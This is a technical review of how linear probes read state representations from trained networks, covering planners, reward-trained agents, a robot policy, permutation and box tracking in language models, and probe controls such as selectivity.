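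Probe accuracy and task success do not always rise together. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares networks that learn to predict how a scene changes in PushT, a simulated block-pushing task. Linear probes recovered the true state with an $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90 from four versions trained with different objectives, but the versions' success rates ranged from 49 to 93 percent. How well a linear probe could read the state therefore cannot explain the differences in success.

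### Language models fine-tuned on plans

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied action training in a much larger, pretrained language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, with nine billion parameters, on written plans from two puzzle domains: Blocksworld, which involves stacking blocks, and Logistics, which involves moving packages by plane. Each example gives the goal, the starting arrangement and a series of valid actions, but not the arrangements in between. The objective is ordinary next-token prediction. On new problems of the sizes used in training, the fine-tuned models reached the goal 97 to 100 percent of the time.

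To build the probe data, Emami and colleagues stopped each plan at a random step and appended every possible next action, valid or not. At each layer, a linear probe took the average hidden state over the action's tokens and predicted whether the action was valid. Often more than 90 percent of the actions were invalid, so they scored the probes with F1. The score rose through the lower layers, reached about 1.0 around the middle layers and stayed there. The action was already in the model's input, so these probes show that the model can detect an invalid action, which is easier than identifying every valid action beforehand.

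Other probes predicted individual facts about the arrangement after the action, and their scores varied widely. In Blocksworld, probes predicted almost perfectly whether the robot arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on which. In Logistics, probes scored lowest on the location of a package. Emami and colleagues point out that the arm is empty about half the time, so its labels are well balanced, while other facts are more often false than true. There were also only 166 test problems, apparently with one example from each for the state probes, so a rare fact would have had few positive cases.

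It is surprising that the probes poorly recover which block is on which, given the near-perfect validity scores. To judge whether block A can be taken off block B, the model must be able to determine whether A is on B. It may compute this only when an action names those two blocks, by attending to the starting arrangement and the actions since. The hidden states for other actions would then not need to contain this information, so probes could score poorly on them even though the model can determine the relation when an action requires it.

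Emami and colleagues also trained models on plans with the full arrangement written out after every action. The state is then a training target, as in the cube study, but as text rather than as labels for a linear classifier. Including the written states made no significant difference to the validity probes, which were already close to perfect. They report probes for individual facts only for models trained without the written states, so it is unclear whether written states would make the poorly decoded facts easier to decode.

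The training plans had a large effect on the models' outputs but not on the validity probes. The table gives the percentage of test plans in which the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Training plans | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80 | 82 |
| Random walks that never return to an earlier state | 36 | 33 |
| Optimal plans | 9 | 4 |

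Probes for validity reached an F1 of about 1.0 with all three kinds of plan. An optimal plan shows one good action in each situation, so a model trained on such plans learns to give that action nearly all the probability. The loss does little to train it to rank the other valid actions above the invalid ones. A probe can therefore distinguish valid from invalid actions using the hidden states even when the output probabilities do not separate them.

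The probes also worked on Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks, although the models had trained on problems with three to five. The model trained on ordinary random walks reached none of the goals on these larger problems, but linear probes still separated its valid actions from its invalid ones.

Emami and colleagues did not compare these results with probes on the original Gemma 2, so some of what they found may come from the model's earlier training on text and code. The study does not show how much fine-tuning added or whether it changed the layer at which probes could first read validity.

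### When reward alone teaches state

Reward gives a model even less direct information about state. Allchin (2026) studied this in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, using small recurrent networks playing a game with a hidden state. At each step a symbol appears, usually 0 or 1. The agent chooses it half the time, and the game picks it at random otherwise. In the parity task, the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if the number is even at the end. The agent sees every symbol, so it could always work out the state.

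The networks were capable of tracking the state. When Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the true state, it was right every time, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. The table shows the results when the only training signal was the final reward. A2C and PPO are reinforcement-learning methods, and PPO is the stronger of the two. In the remainder task, the symbols form a binary number and the state is its remainder after division by three. Probe gain is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state.

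| Task and training | Reward, as a share of the best possible | Probe gain |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, random play | 0.67 | – |
| Parity, A2C | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Parity, PPO | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Remainder, random play | 0.48 | – |
| Remainder, A2C | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Remainder, PPO | 0.96 | 0.34 |

With five times as much training, A2C nearly matched PPO on the remainder task but made no progress on parity. The same objective can therefore produce a readable state or no readable state, depending on the training method and the task.

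Allchin also added a loss on the true state to PPO, which helped most on the tasks where training on reward alone improved the probe least. For division by three, reward alone produced 99 percent of the probe gain seen with the added loss. For division by 11, it produced only 31 percent, and adding the state loss raised the reward from 0.46 to about 0.89.

Parity shows why reward can be such a weak teacher. A single random symbol makes an odd or even total equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An early action therefore affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every later step. For tasks of this kind, Allchin proves that the training signal for an action $s$ steps before the end is at most proportional to

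$$\big(c+(1-c)\,\sigma\big)^s$$

where $c$ is the probability that the agent controls a step and $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. For parity $\sigma=0$, so with $c=0.5$ and ten steps to go, the bound has shrunk by a factor of 1,024. The proof assumes that the agent's later choices ignore what has happened since. An agent that has learned to react can escape the bound, but it first has to learn from that weak signal. A state label at every step avoids the problem because the loss at each step depends directly on the hidden state there.

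In both tasks, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. A walker on a grid breaks this rule if it stays put when it hits a wall, because a step east can then lead to the same square from two different squares. Allchin generated 103 random tasks that obey the rule and trained agents on them with PPO. In 86 of them, the probes achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. This also happened in 20 of 50 tasks that break the rule.

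The agent earned at least 85 percent of the best possible reward in only two of these 106 failures, so agents rarely did well without a readable state. Agents with a readable state but a low reward were easier to find. For example, in a task where the sequence had to end with 1000, the probe gain was 0.62 but the agent earned only 41 percent of the best possible reward.

An additional prediction loss can sometimes replace state labels. For division by five, Allchin added a symbol at each step that revealed the state a tenth of the time and was otherwise random. With reward alone, the probe gain rose from 0.17 to 0.38. When the agent also had to predict the symbol, the gain reached 0.47, about the same as with training on the true state. Like the walker's wall reports, which depend on the walker's location, the symbol gives partial evidence about the state. This suggests that predicting observations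 can teach state well if the observations depend on the state.

### A preliminary test with language models

Allchin also tried these tasks on Qwen2.5 models, with each step written as text and arbitrary names for the symbols. The models had to act without writing out their reasoning, because written reasoning could have stored the state outside the hidden states. Before the three-billion-parameter model was trained on the task, a linear probe on it identified the remainder after division by five with a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible states) of 0.61 in episodes of eight symbols, compared with 0.20 by chance. In episodes of 24 symbols, the probe was close to chance.

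Training directly on the state did not overcome this limit. On the remainder tasks, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters achieved 48 to 62 percent of the possible improvement over chance with eight symbols, but only 13 to 25 percent with 24 symbols. Larger models did no better on the longer sequences. Each result comes from a single run that trained a small set of added weights, so more extensive training might do better.

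Probe accuracy did not track reward in these models. For division by seven, five of six PPO runs came close to the best possible reward and then collapsed. At one peak, the model earned 86 percent of the best possible reward while the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.46. After another run collapsed, the model earned only 6 percent, but the probe still scored 0.78. The probe had scored 0.87 on the untrained model, so reward training did not create the readable state here. Allchin used whichever layer did best on validation episodes, so these scores do not show whether the readout moved between layers.

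### State changes in a robot policy

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali et al., 2025) compared layers in OpenVLA, a robot controller built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. OpenVLA receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements of a robot arm. Molinari and colleagues describe OpenVLA's training as reinforcement learning, but it learned by imitating recorded actions, without a reward, so its objective is closer to move prediction on the cube than to Allchin's tasks.

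Most of the current scene is already visible in the image, so they probed for how the scene would change. Their target was

$$\Delta e_{t\to t+K}=e_{t+K}-e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the average embedding of the image at step $t$. They fitted linear and nonlinear probes to 400 episodes at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, and compared them with probes on the embeddings. The table gives the range of $R^2$ for the best probes across four sets of tasks. Some of these probes used the embedding together with the hidden state.

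| Steps ahead ($K$) | Best $R^2$ | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09–0.18 | 7 in all four sets |
| 3 | 0.16–0.32 | 7 in three, 22 in one |
| 10 | 0.33–0.55 | 15 in three, 22 in one |
| 30 | 0.52–0.67 | 15 in three, 22 in one |

The best probes on hidden states beat those on embeddings throughout, and linear probes did at least as well as nonlinear ones in nearly all comparisons. Molinari and colleagues conclude that state changes are easiest to read from the middle layers. This fits the results for longer horizons, but for a single step the best layer was the lowest one they probed, so the true peak might be lower. Because they probed only four layers, when layer 15 did best, the true peak could be anywhere from layer 8 to layer 21.

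The probe may partly be reading out the robot's intended movement. How the scene changes over the next 30 steps depends on what the arm does, so a hidden state that contains the next action also contains information about the next image. The target is also less precise than the position of a cup or the arm, because averaging over the image discards where each change occurs. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) avoids both the coarse target and the gaps between layers. It fits probes to all 33 sets of hidden states in OpenVLA's language model, with separate labels for relations such as "the bowl is on the plate" and for the object the arm should move towards next.

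Molinari and colleagues also probed an early checkpoint of OpenVLA and found that probes on hidden states did not consistently outperform probes on embeddings. In versions fine-tuned on the test tasks, hidden states had a smaller advantage over embeddings than in the main model. The amount and variety of training therefore changed how much better the probes did on hidden states, even though the objective was still to imitate actions.

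### Need, strength and depth

Whether an objective requires the state is a poor guide to whether a probe can read it.

| Objective | Variable probed | Does good output require it? | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube colours | Cube colours | Yes, in linear form at the last layer | Strong |
| Cube moves | Cube colours | Yes, but in any format | Weaker |
| Text of optimal plans | Validity of any action | Only for the actions in the plan | Nearly perfect from the middle layers |
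| Final reward, parity | Odd or even | Yes, for the best possible reward | Near chance with A2C, partial with PPO |
| Robot actions | Future change in the image | Only as far as it affects the action | Best at layers 7 to 22, depending on the horizon |

An agent that needs parity to play well may never receive a strong enough signal to learn it. The planning models could distinguish valid from invalid actions even though their training gave them little incentive to rank those actions. What a model represents therefore depends on its training signal and what it had already learned, as well as on what the ideal output requires.

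The evidence is much better for differences in strength than in depth. Only the cube study compares full probe curves for models that differ mainly in their objective, and even there, stronger readout can look like earlier readout. Suppose a probe scores 25 percent on the embeddings of two eight-layer models, with these invented scores higher up:

| Model | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
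|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on moves | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |
| Trained on moves and state | 40 | 55 | 70 | 85 |

With a fixed threshold of 40 percent, the state becomes readable at layer 6 in the moves-only model and at layer 2 in the state-trained model. But both models reach half of their gain at layer 4, so the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. To show that state labels make the state readable at an earlier layer, a study would also have to find that the state-trained model reaches a given share of its own gain at an earlier layer.

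## What early and late readout say about where state is computed

A probe curve shows only the depth at which the walker's position reaches the probed vector in a form that the probe can use. If a probe can read the position from layer 3 in one model and only from layer 6 in another, it doesn't follow that the second model works out the position three layers later, because no layer can add information about the input.

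### What depth can and cannot add

In a transformer, the hidden states of all positions at one layer are a function of the hidden states at the layer below. Let $H^\ell$ stand for all the hidden states at layer $\ell$ up to position $t$. The data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, then gives

$$I(s_t;H^{\ell+1})\;\le\; I(s_t;H^{\ell})\;\le\; I(s_t;X_{1:t})$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The inequality covers the positions taken together, but a probe usually gets only one of them. The vector $h_t^{\ell+1}$ depends on $h_1^\ell,\dots,h_t^\ell$, so it can contain more about the state than $h_t^\ell$ did. A probe at one position can therefore improve with depth either because attention has brought information there or because a layer has made it linear.

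*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses the same theorem to prove that a fixed word embedding never contains more information about a word's properties than a vector computed from the word in context. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) points out the awkward consequence that a model's vectors for a sentence contain exactly the information in the sentence. It proposes measuring how much information a learner with limited data can extract, which processing can increase. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between contained and extractable information with a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code. The code contains more information than the displayed picture, but someone near the lion could use only the picture.

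### A light with two switches

A staircase light with two switches is the simplest case of a state that is present but not linear. Let $a$ and $b$ be the switch positions, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The light is on when they differ, so its state is $s=a\ \mathrm{XOR}\ b$ (exclusive or).

Logistic regression on $(a,b)$ does no better than chance. Its loss is lowest when every weight is zero, which gives each case a probability of 0.5 and a loss of $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. A linear threshold chosen for accuracy can get three of the four cases right, using the rule "on if $a+b>0.5$".

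No linear rule classifies all four cases correctly. Suppose a score $w_a a+w_b b+c$ is positive exactly when the light is on. The case $(0,0)$ requires $c<0$, and the cases $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ require $w_a+c>0$ and $w_b+c>0$. Adding the last two gives $w_a+w_b+c>-c>0$, so the score is also positive for $(1,1)$, when the light is off. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits this observation to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

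Now let the next layer add one feature, $a\ \mathrm{AND}\ b$, which a single unit can compute as $\max(0,a+b-1)$. The state becomes exactly linear:

$$s=a+b-2\,(a\ \mathrm{AND}\ b)$$

Probe accuracy jumps to 100 percent, although the new feature contains nothing that $a$ and $b$ did not already determine.

Such a jump can occur without training. Alain and Bengio found that the random layers of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits cut probe error from 8 to 2 percent, with the largest improvement at the first nonlinear step.

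The probe's settings can also change the layer at which the jump appears. *Compressed Computation* (2025) gives linear readouts for one input and the XOR of two inputs in a toy network related to computing ANDs. Both readouts work, but the largest weight is 4 for the single input and 13.3 for the XOR. A probe that strongly penalizes large weights might therefore miss the XOR at this layer and find it only at a later layer where the model had amplified it.

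### Five shapes of probe curve

Most probe curves have one of five shapes, and each has several possible explanations.

| Shape | Possible explanations | Measurements that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| High from the first layer | The current token gives the state away; a simple function of the inputs gives it; the model computes it in one step | Linear probes on the embedding, on the whole input sequence and on an untrained network |
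| Gradual rise | Every example improves a little at each layer; each example becomes readable suddenly, but at different layers | Separate curves for short and long sequences, or for easy and hard ones |
| Late jump | Attention brings the state from another position; a layer makes it linear; the probe is reading the model's coming output | A nonlinear probe one layer lower, probes at other positions, and a comparison with what the output alone reveals |
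| Rise, then fall | The output prediction displaces the state; the state remains in a nonlinear form; only the part that the token itself supplies fades | Nonlinear probes near the top, and a probe that also receives the embedding |
| Flat near chance | The model never computes the state; the state is nonlinear; it is spread over several positions or layers; the model computes it only on request | Nonlinear probes, probes on several positions or layers joined together, and the same text with a question added |

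Kim's models with separate storage and prediction vectors tested whether predicting the output displaces stored information.

*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) reports that readout of the final token improves gradually, with the probe's loss falling across the second half of the network. Late in training, the loss takes more layers to reach the best possible value.

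To interpret a late jump, we can compare a state that the model must compute with one that it only has to carry forward. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a task of each kind. In the first, the text gives a required count and a completed count, and the label is whether they are equal. For any two numbers, the data includes all four pairings, so neither count alone predicts the label and the task is equivalent to XOR. In the second, the text sets a value of 0 or 1 at the start, and the label is that value. Both texts can include up to 256 irrelevant updates before the probed token. If both labels became readable at the same layer, moving information to the end of the text would probably explain the late jump. If the equality label became readable later, the extra layers may have compared the counts.

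### Four ways to track a permutation

A gradual rise needs the most careful interpretation, because different algorithms can produce it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains how depth limits a transformer that updates its state one token at a time. If $s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$, each update uses up at least one layer, because attention reads only from the layer below and the new state must therefore lie above the old one. A model can avoid this if a sequence of updates reduces to one simpler function, as when a walker's moves add up to a displacement.

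*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) works out what probe results several algorithms would produce. The paper's models tracked the order of three or five objects through sequences of 100 reorderings. Many other state-tracking problems reduce to the version with five objects. Most of the models were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters and 12 layers, fine-tuned to output the order after every step. The loss was therefore a state loss, as in the cube experiments.

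Let $a_0,a_1,\dots$ be the reorderings. The state at position $t$ is the product $s_t=a_0a_1\cdots a_t$. The four candidate algorithms differ in what the hidden state at position $t$ contains after layer $\ell$.

| Algorithm | Contents at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ | States readable out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | $s_t$ if $\ell\ge t$, otherwise only $a_t$ | About $\ell$ |
| Parallel | $s_t$ from some fixed layer onward | All, from that layer |
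| Associative | The product of the last $2^\ell$ reorderings | $2^\ell$, up to 100 |
| Parity-associative | Parity from a fixed layer; the rest as in the associative algorithm | $2^\ell$, but parity for all from the fixed layer |

The associative algorithm works because $(a_0a_1)(a_2a_3)$ equals $a_0a_1a_2a_3$. The first layer combines neighbouring pairs, the second combines pairs of pairs, and so on. After four layers a probe should read about 16 of the 100 states, compared with about four for the sequential algorithm. Seven layers are enough for all 100, because $2^7=128$, while a 12-layer model using the sequential algorithm would compute only about 12 steps.

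Parity is whether a reordering takes an odd or even number of swaps. A model can find the parity of the current state by counting the odd reorderings so far, using a number of layers that does not grow with sequence length. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible states. For three objects, a parallel method can also find the whole state in a fixed number of layers, but five objects are thought to need a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

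Li, Guo and Andreas also used patching, a causal intervention. They changed the first reordering, ran the model on the altered sequence, and replaced the hidden states of the first few positions at one layer with those from the original run. The number of positions they must replace to restore the original answer shows how far the effect of the first reordering has spread by that layer. Under the sequential algorithm, this number grows by one per layer. Under the associative algorithm, it roughly doubles. Under the parallel algorithm, replacing the first position is enough up to a fixed layer, after which only replacing the whole sequence works. Under the parity-associative algorithm, replacing a prefix whose length doubles with each layer should restore part of the answer, but after the early layers, restoring all of it should require replacing the whole sequence.

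The trained models matched either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, and the two methods agreed on which one each model matched. The models showed no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithm. Li, Guo and Andreas note that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an algorithm, since real mechanisms are probably messier.

Probes fitted separately by sequence length could read longer sequences only at deeper layers. The average curve therefore rose smoothly largely because it combined examples that became readable at different depths. In the parity-associative models for three objects, the probe assigned the right order a probability of about one third around the second layer. Three of the six possible orders have each parity, so this is the probability we would expect if the probe could read only the parity.

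Some associative models also reproduced the XOR problem. A linear probe could read the full order from their last layer but could not read its parity from any layer. The order determines its parity, so the information was there. If parity had been the only target, the probe's curve would have been flat even though these models had, in effect, computed parity.

### Boxes whose contents change

Pretrained language models may handle ordinary text quite differently. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used short texts that place objects in seven boxes, then add, remove or move objects, and end with a query such as "Box 1 contains the". They fitted linear probes to CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B at the final "the".

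One set of probes predicted which box, if any, each object was in. Another predicted only whether each object was in the queried box. In CodeLlama, the all-box probes' accuracy on objects mentioned in the text stayed below 0.3 at every layer, with chance at about 0.12. The queried-box probes reached nearly 0.9. Llama showed the same pattern.

These two scores are not directly comparable. With seven boxes, most mentioned objects are not in the queried box, so a probe that always answered "absent" would be right about six times in seven. Tang and colleagues recognise this problem and report recall and precision for objects that are present. The CodeLlama figures are percentages.

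| Token probed | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box number in a sentence that changes the box | 88 | 29 | 13 |
| Box number in the query | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| "the", at the end of the query | 89 | 63 | 57 |

Accuracy is almost the same in the top and bottom rows, but precision is more than four times as high at the end of the query. The contents of Box 1 are much easier to read after the query has named the box than after the sentence that last changed them. If the model kept a running record of each box, they should already be readable after that sentence. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts from across the text only when the query shows which ones matter.

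Tang and colleagues also tested whether the last token works through the changes in order, one layer after another. If it did, the contents of the box before the last change should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. But probes for earlier contents peaked at about the same layers as probes for the final contents, even when the analysis included only texts that the model had answered correctly. This suggests that the last token collects the facts in parallel instead of applying the changes in order.

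The test of earlier contents counts against the sequential algorithm but not the associative one, which would not put earlier states in lower layers. At the last position, the associative algorithm holds the combined effect of the most recent changes until the final state is complete. The low precision at the box numbers is better evidence against the associative algorithm, because it would eventually store the current state at every position.

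Even this evidence has a gap, because Tang and colleagues probed the box numbers in the change sentences only at the last layer. Later tokens cannot attend to that layer's output, and stored context can fade there, as it does in Kim's ordinary transformer. Probing the middle layers would be a fairer test. The models also did poorly on the task with the prompt used for probing. CodeLlama gave the exact contents only 12.6 percent of the time after one relevant change, even without counting empty boxes, so a weak readout of all the boxes may partly reflect weak tracking.

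The models' mistakes support the idea that they gather facts instead of keeping a record. If a text says to remove a hat from Box 0 but the hat is in Box 3, a correct record of Box 3 would not change. In such cases, CodeLlama still left out the object 84 percent of the time and Llama 49 percent. Both seem to mark an object as removed wherever it is. But when a text removed an object and then put it back, CodeLlama left it out 62 percent of the time and Llama only 1 percent, so Llama, the larger model, takes some account of order.

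Tang and colleagues suspect that their results differ from those of Li, Guo and Andreas because the box texts name the objects that move. A model can often locate an object from the last sentence that mentions it. A reordering such as "swap the first and third" doesn't name the objects, so the model has to work out what was in those places.

The difference in training objectives may matter just as much. Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to output the state after every reordering, so the models had to compute the state at every position. In the box texts, no word before the query has to reveal what is in a box, so next-token prediction does little to train the model to store a complete list. Fine-tuning a model to output the contents of all seven boxes after every sentence would test this explanation. If the objective is responsible, the contents should become readable at the box numbers.

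### An approximate belief that later steps correct

A gradual rise can also occur because lower layers contain a different quantity that resembles the state. This happens with belief states, which are probabilities over the hidden states of the process that generates the data. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that transformers trained on next-token prediction represent these probabilities linearly. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how a single-layer transformer computes them in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*.

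Their data came from a process with three hidden conditions, each of which favours one of three tokens. The correct method, Bayesian updating, is recursive, because each new belief depends on the previous one. Attention handles all positions at once and cannot do this directly. Instead, it starts from the average probability of each condition and adds a separate correction for each token:

$$\hat b_t=P(s_t)+\sum_{j=1}^{t}\big[P(s_t\mid x_j)-P(s_t)\big]$$

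In one setting, the process keeps its condition with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. Each condition produces its favoured token 60 percent of the time. The effect of a token therefore shrinks to 0.55 of its previous size at each step, and the attention weights in the trained model fell at about that rate.

When the same token appears three times in a row, the formula gives the condition favoured by that token a probability of $0.33+0.27+0.15+0.08=0.83$, whereas the correct probability is 0.79. In a long run of that token, the formula's probability approaches 0.93 and the correct one approaches 0.82. The formula overstates the probability because it treats each token as independent evidence, even though the earlier tokens make the later ones more likely. In the trained model, the feedforward network after attention turned this approximate belief into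 the correct one.

A linear probe for the correct belief would probably do fairly well after attention and better after the feedforward network. That rise alone would look like one quantity becoming clearer. Piotrowski and colleagues could distinguish the approximate belief from the correct one because they had worked out the approximation beforehand and compared the hidden states with both. They compared shapes along the directions in which the hidden states varied most, instead of fitting probes. Both stages occur within one layer, so probing only layer outputs would miss the approximation.

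The architecture limits this solution. If the process tends to change condition at every step, evidence from consecutive tokens should count with opposite signs, but attention weights cannot be negative. In this case, models with one attention head represented the belief incompletely, and adding a second head fixed this. A state could therefore be read out poorly because the model has too few heads, even if its training objective is suitable.

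A belief state can also be spread across several layers. In data where every third token is the XOR of the two random tokens before it, researchers recovered the belief state only by concatenating the hidden states of all the layers. For such data, probing each layer separately would miss the belief state.

### Intermediate states in latent reasoning

Some models get around the limit on depth with latent chain-of-thought, which means they compute several extra vectors before answering instead of writing out reasoning steps. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) probed three-layer transformers trained with one such method, CODI. Each network learns to answer in two ways, either after writing out each intermediate result as text or after computing six "thought" vectors. Training also pulls the hidden state just before the answer when the network uses vectors towards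 the corresponding hidden state when it uses text.

The task was a chain of sums in which each result feeds the next:

$$s_t=s_{t-1}\,x_t+1 \pmod{50}$$

When the chain had two steps, linear probes could read the intermediate result at all six thought vectors. With three steps, they could usually read both intermediate results. With four or more, they could usually read only the last one or two. Adding more thought vectors, up to 20, did not reliably lengthen the chain of readable states.

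Liang and Pan attribute this to how much of the past a model can discard and still do the task. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the differences between earlier states disappear. About 59 percent of the multipliers from 1 to 49 share a factor with 50 and merge states like this, so the final answer depends mainly on the last few steps. With a prime modulus such as 41, no multiplier merges states, and the answer depends on the whole history. The intermediate results were no longer readable in that case, but the models also got far fewer answers right, so they had probably failed to learn the task rather than found a hidden way to do it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where Liang and Pan directly controlled how many states each step merged.

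Probes could still read the intermediate result at later thought vectors, where it had little or no effect on the answer. Liang and Pan took pairs of two-step problems with the same last number but different intermediate results and swapped their hidden states at one position. Just before the first thought vector, the swap produced the other problem's answer 90.1 percent of the time. At the fifth it did so 0.5 percent of the time, and at the sixth never, although probes could read the result at both. A state could likewise remain readable many layers after the model last uses it.

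The training objective also affected what was readable. On chains of 31 steps, removing only the loss that matched hidden states left the last intermediate results readable, but also removing the training on written steps made them unreadable. Training the model to write out the states as text therefore seems to have made them readable in the thought vectors, even though no loss required them to be there.

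### When one objective gives earlier readout than another

In the example of the two walker models, if a probe succeeds at layer 3 of one model and does much worse on the raw inputs, this is good evidence that the position is available by layer 3. That sets an upper limit on the depth of the computation. A probe on the other model fails before layer 6, but this does not set a lower limit, because the position could still be available in those layers. It could be encoded nonlinearly or still be at other tokens, or the model could compute it only when a prediction depends on it.

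An earlier readout can still matter for what the model does next. Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man with a fishing pole who drives to "the bank". A model may identify this as a river bank only in its deeper layers. At later words, the layers up to that depth can't use this interpretation, and the model may then generate the claim that the bank probably has a cash machine. If a training objective moves the state to lower layers, more layers at later positions can use it, whether or not the model computes it in fewer steps.

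The choice of test data can shift a curve by several layers. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. For a model that uses the associative algorithm, doubling the sequence length raises the layer at which half of the states are readable by one. A study that probes one model on walks of 25 steps and another on walks of 100 could find a two-layer difference between identical models. A fair comparison requires testing both models on the same sequences and plotting a separate curve for each length.

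Even then, the difference may not come from the objective, so comparing one model per objective is not enough. Li, Guo and Andreas found that the order of the training data alone could determine whether a model learned the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and so whether parity was readable early or not at all. Changing the architecture can also shift readout, as it did in Kim's models.

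A change of objective can have a consistent effect, though. GPT-2 models, which otherwise split about evenly between the two algorithms, learned the parity-associative one when first trained to predict parity. Models first trained on next-token prediction over sequences with a simple topic structure always learned the associative one. Next-token training on random sequences made no difference, so the effect depended on the content of the earlier training. Li, Guo and Andreas identified the algorithms in these runs from how well the models handled sequences of different lengths, not from full probe curves, so the shift in the depth at which parity can be read out is an inference.

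To show that one objective makes a model compute the state later, researchers would need several runs per objective and evidence that the state is not already present in another form. More powerful probes can help find such a form, but a strong enough probe with access to every position could compute the state from the embeddings itself. Patching avoids this problem because it tests the model's own computation. If replacing activations at earlier positions stops affecting the answer after layer 3 in one model and after layer 6 in a model trained on the other objective, the second model's answer depends on those positions for three more layers.

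## Ways a probe can score well without a state representation

A probe can score well by memorizing its training labels, by reading input that the network merely passes along, or by exploiting regularities in the test data. In these cases, the score doesn't reflect something the trained model represents, so a curve of scores across layers can't be used to infer the depth at which the model represents state. Each problem needs its own control, because a probe that passes one control can still fail another.

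### A probe that learns the task itself

If a word is nearly always a noun, a probe only has to identify the word and remember its label, whether or not the model represents parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Only memorization can solve this control task. They then defined

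$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 percent on random ones. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

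Selectivity can also change how we read a comparison between layers. These are the results for linear probes, in percent:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes predict parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2. But word identity is also easier to read from layer 1, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses it to make its predictions. A small drop in probe accuracy between layers may therefore reflect a loss of information about the input words rather than about the state.

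This control does not suit a walker whose record uses only a dozen different tokens, because any probe could memorize a dozen labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead labels each sequence with the complete series of true states from another sequence chosen at random. This breaks the link between hidden states and labels but preserves how labels change over time. When the task was to track the order of three objects, the control probes scored about 18 percent, the same as guessing the most common order at each step, while the real probe on a transformer scored 94 percent.

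### How simple a probe should be

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* favours probes that cannot memorize much. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues the opposite. For a variable $s$ and a hidden state $h$, a probe's cross-entropy $H_q(s\mid h)$ gives a lower bound on their mutual information:

$$I(s;h)\;\ge\;H(s)-H_q(s\mid h)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the uncertainty about $s$ before seeing $h$. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however complex. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a hidden state containing the information. The paper also objects that selectivity gives higher scores to probes that memorize poorly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

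An alternative is to keep the probe strong and compare its accuracy on the hidden state with its accuracy on a vector for the word alone. When probes predicted parts of speech, hidden states from multilingual BERT, a masked language model, beat these word vectors in only five of 11 languages. In the other six, the gain was zero or slightly negative. The true gain can't be negative, because the hidden state determines the word, so where the measured gain was negative, even the best of 50 trained probes missed information in the hidden state.

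A perfect probe would reveal something about the language but nothing about the model, because a sentence's hidden states contain the same information as the sentence. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) leaves open how to define ease of extraction. Hewitt and colleagues later proposed measuring the information that a chosen family of probes can extract, and they argue that the reason for choosing a family should come from outside the theory. One such reason to choose linear probes is that a transformer's layers read the residual stream through linear maps. *Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position and reports the best accuracy available at each level of probe complexity.

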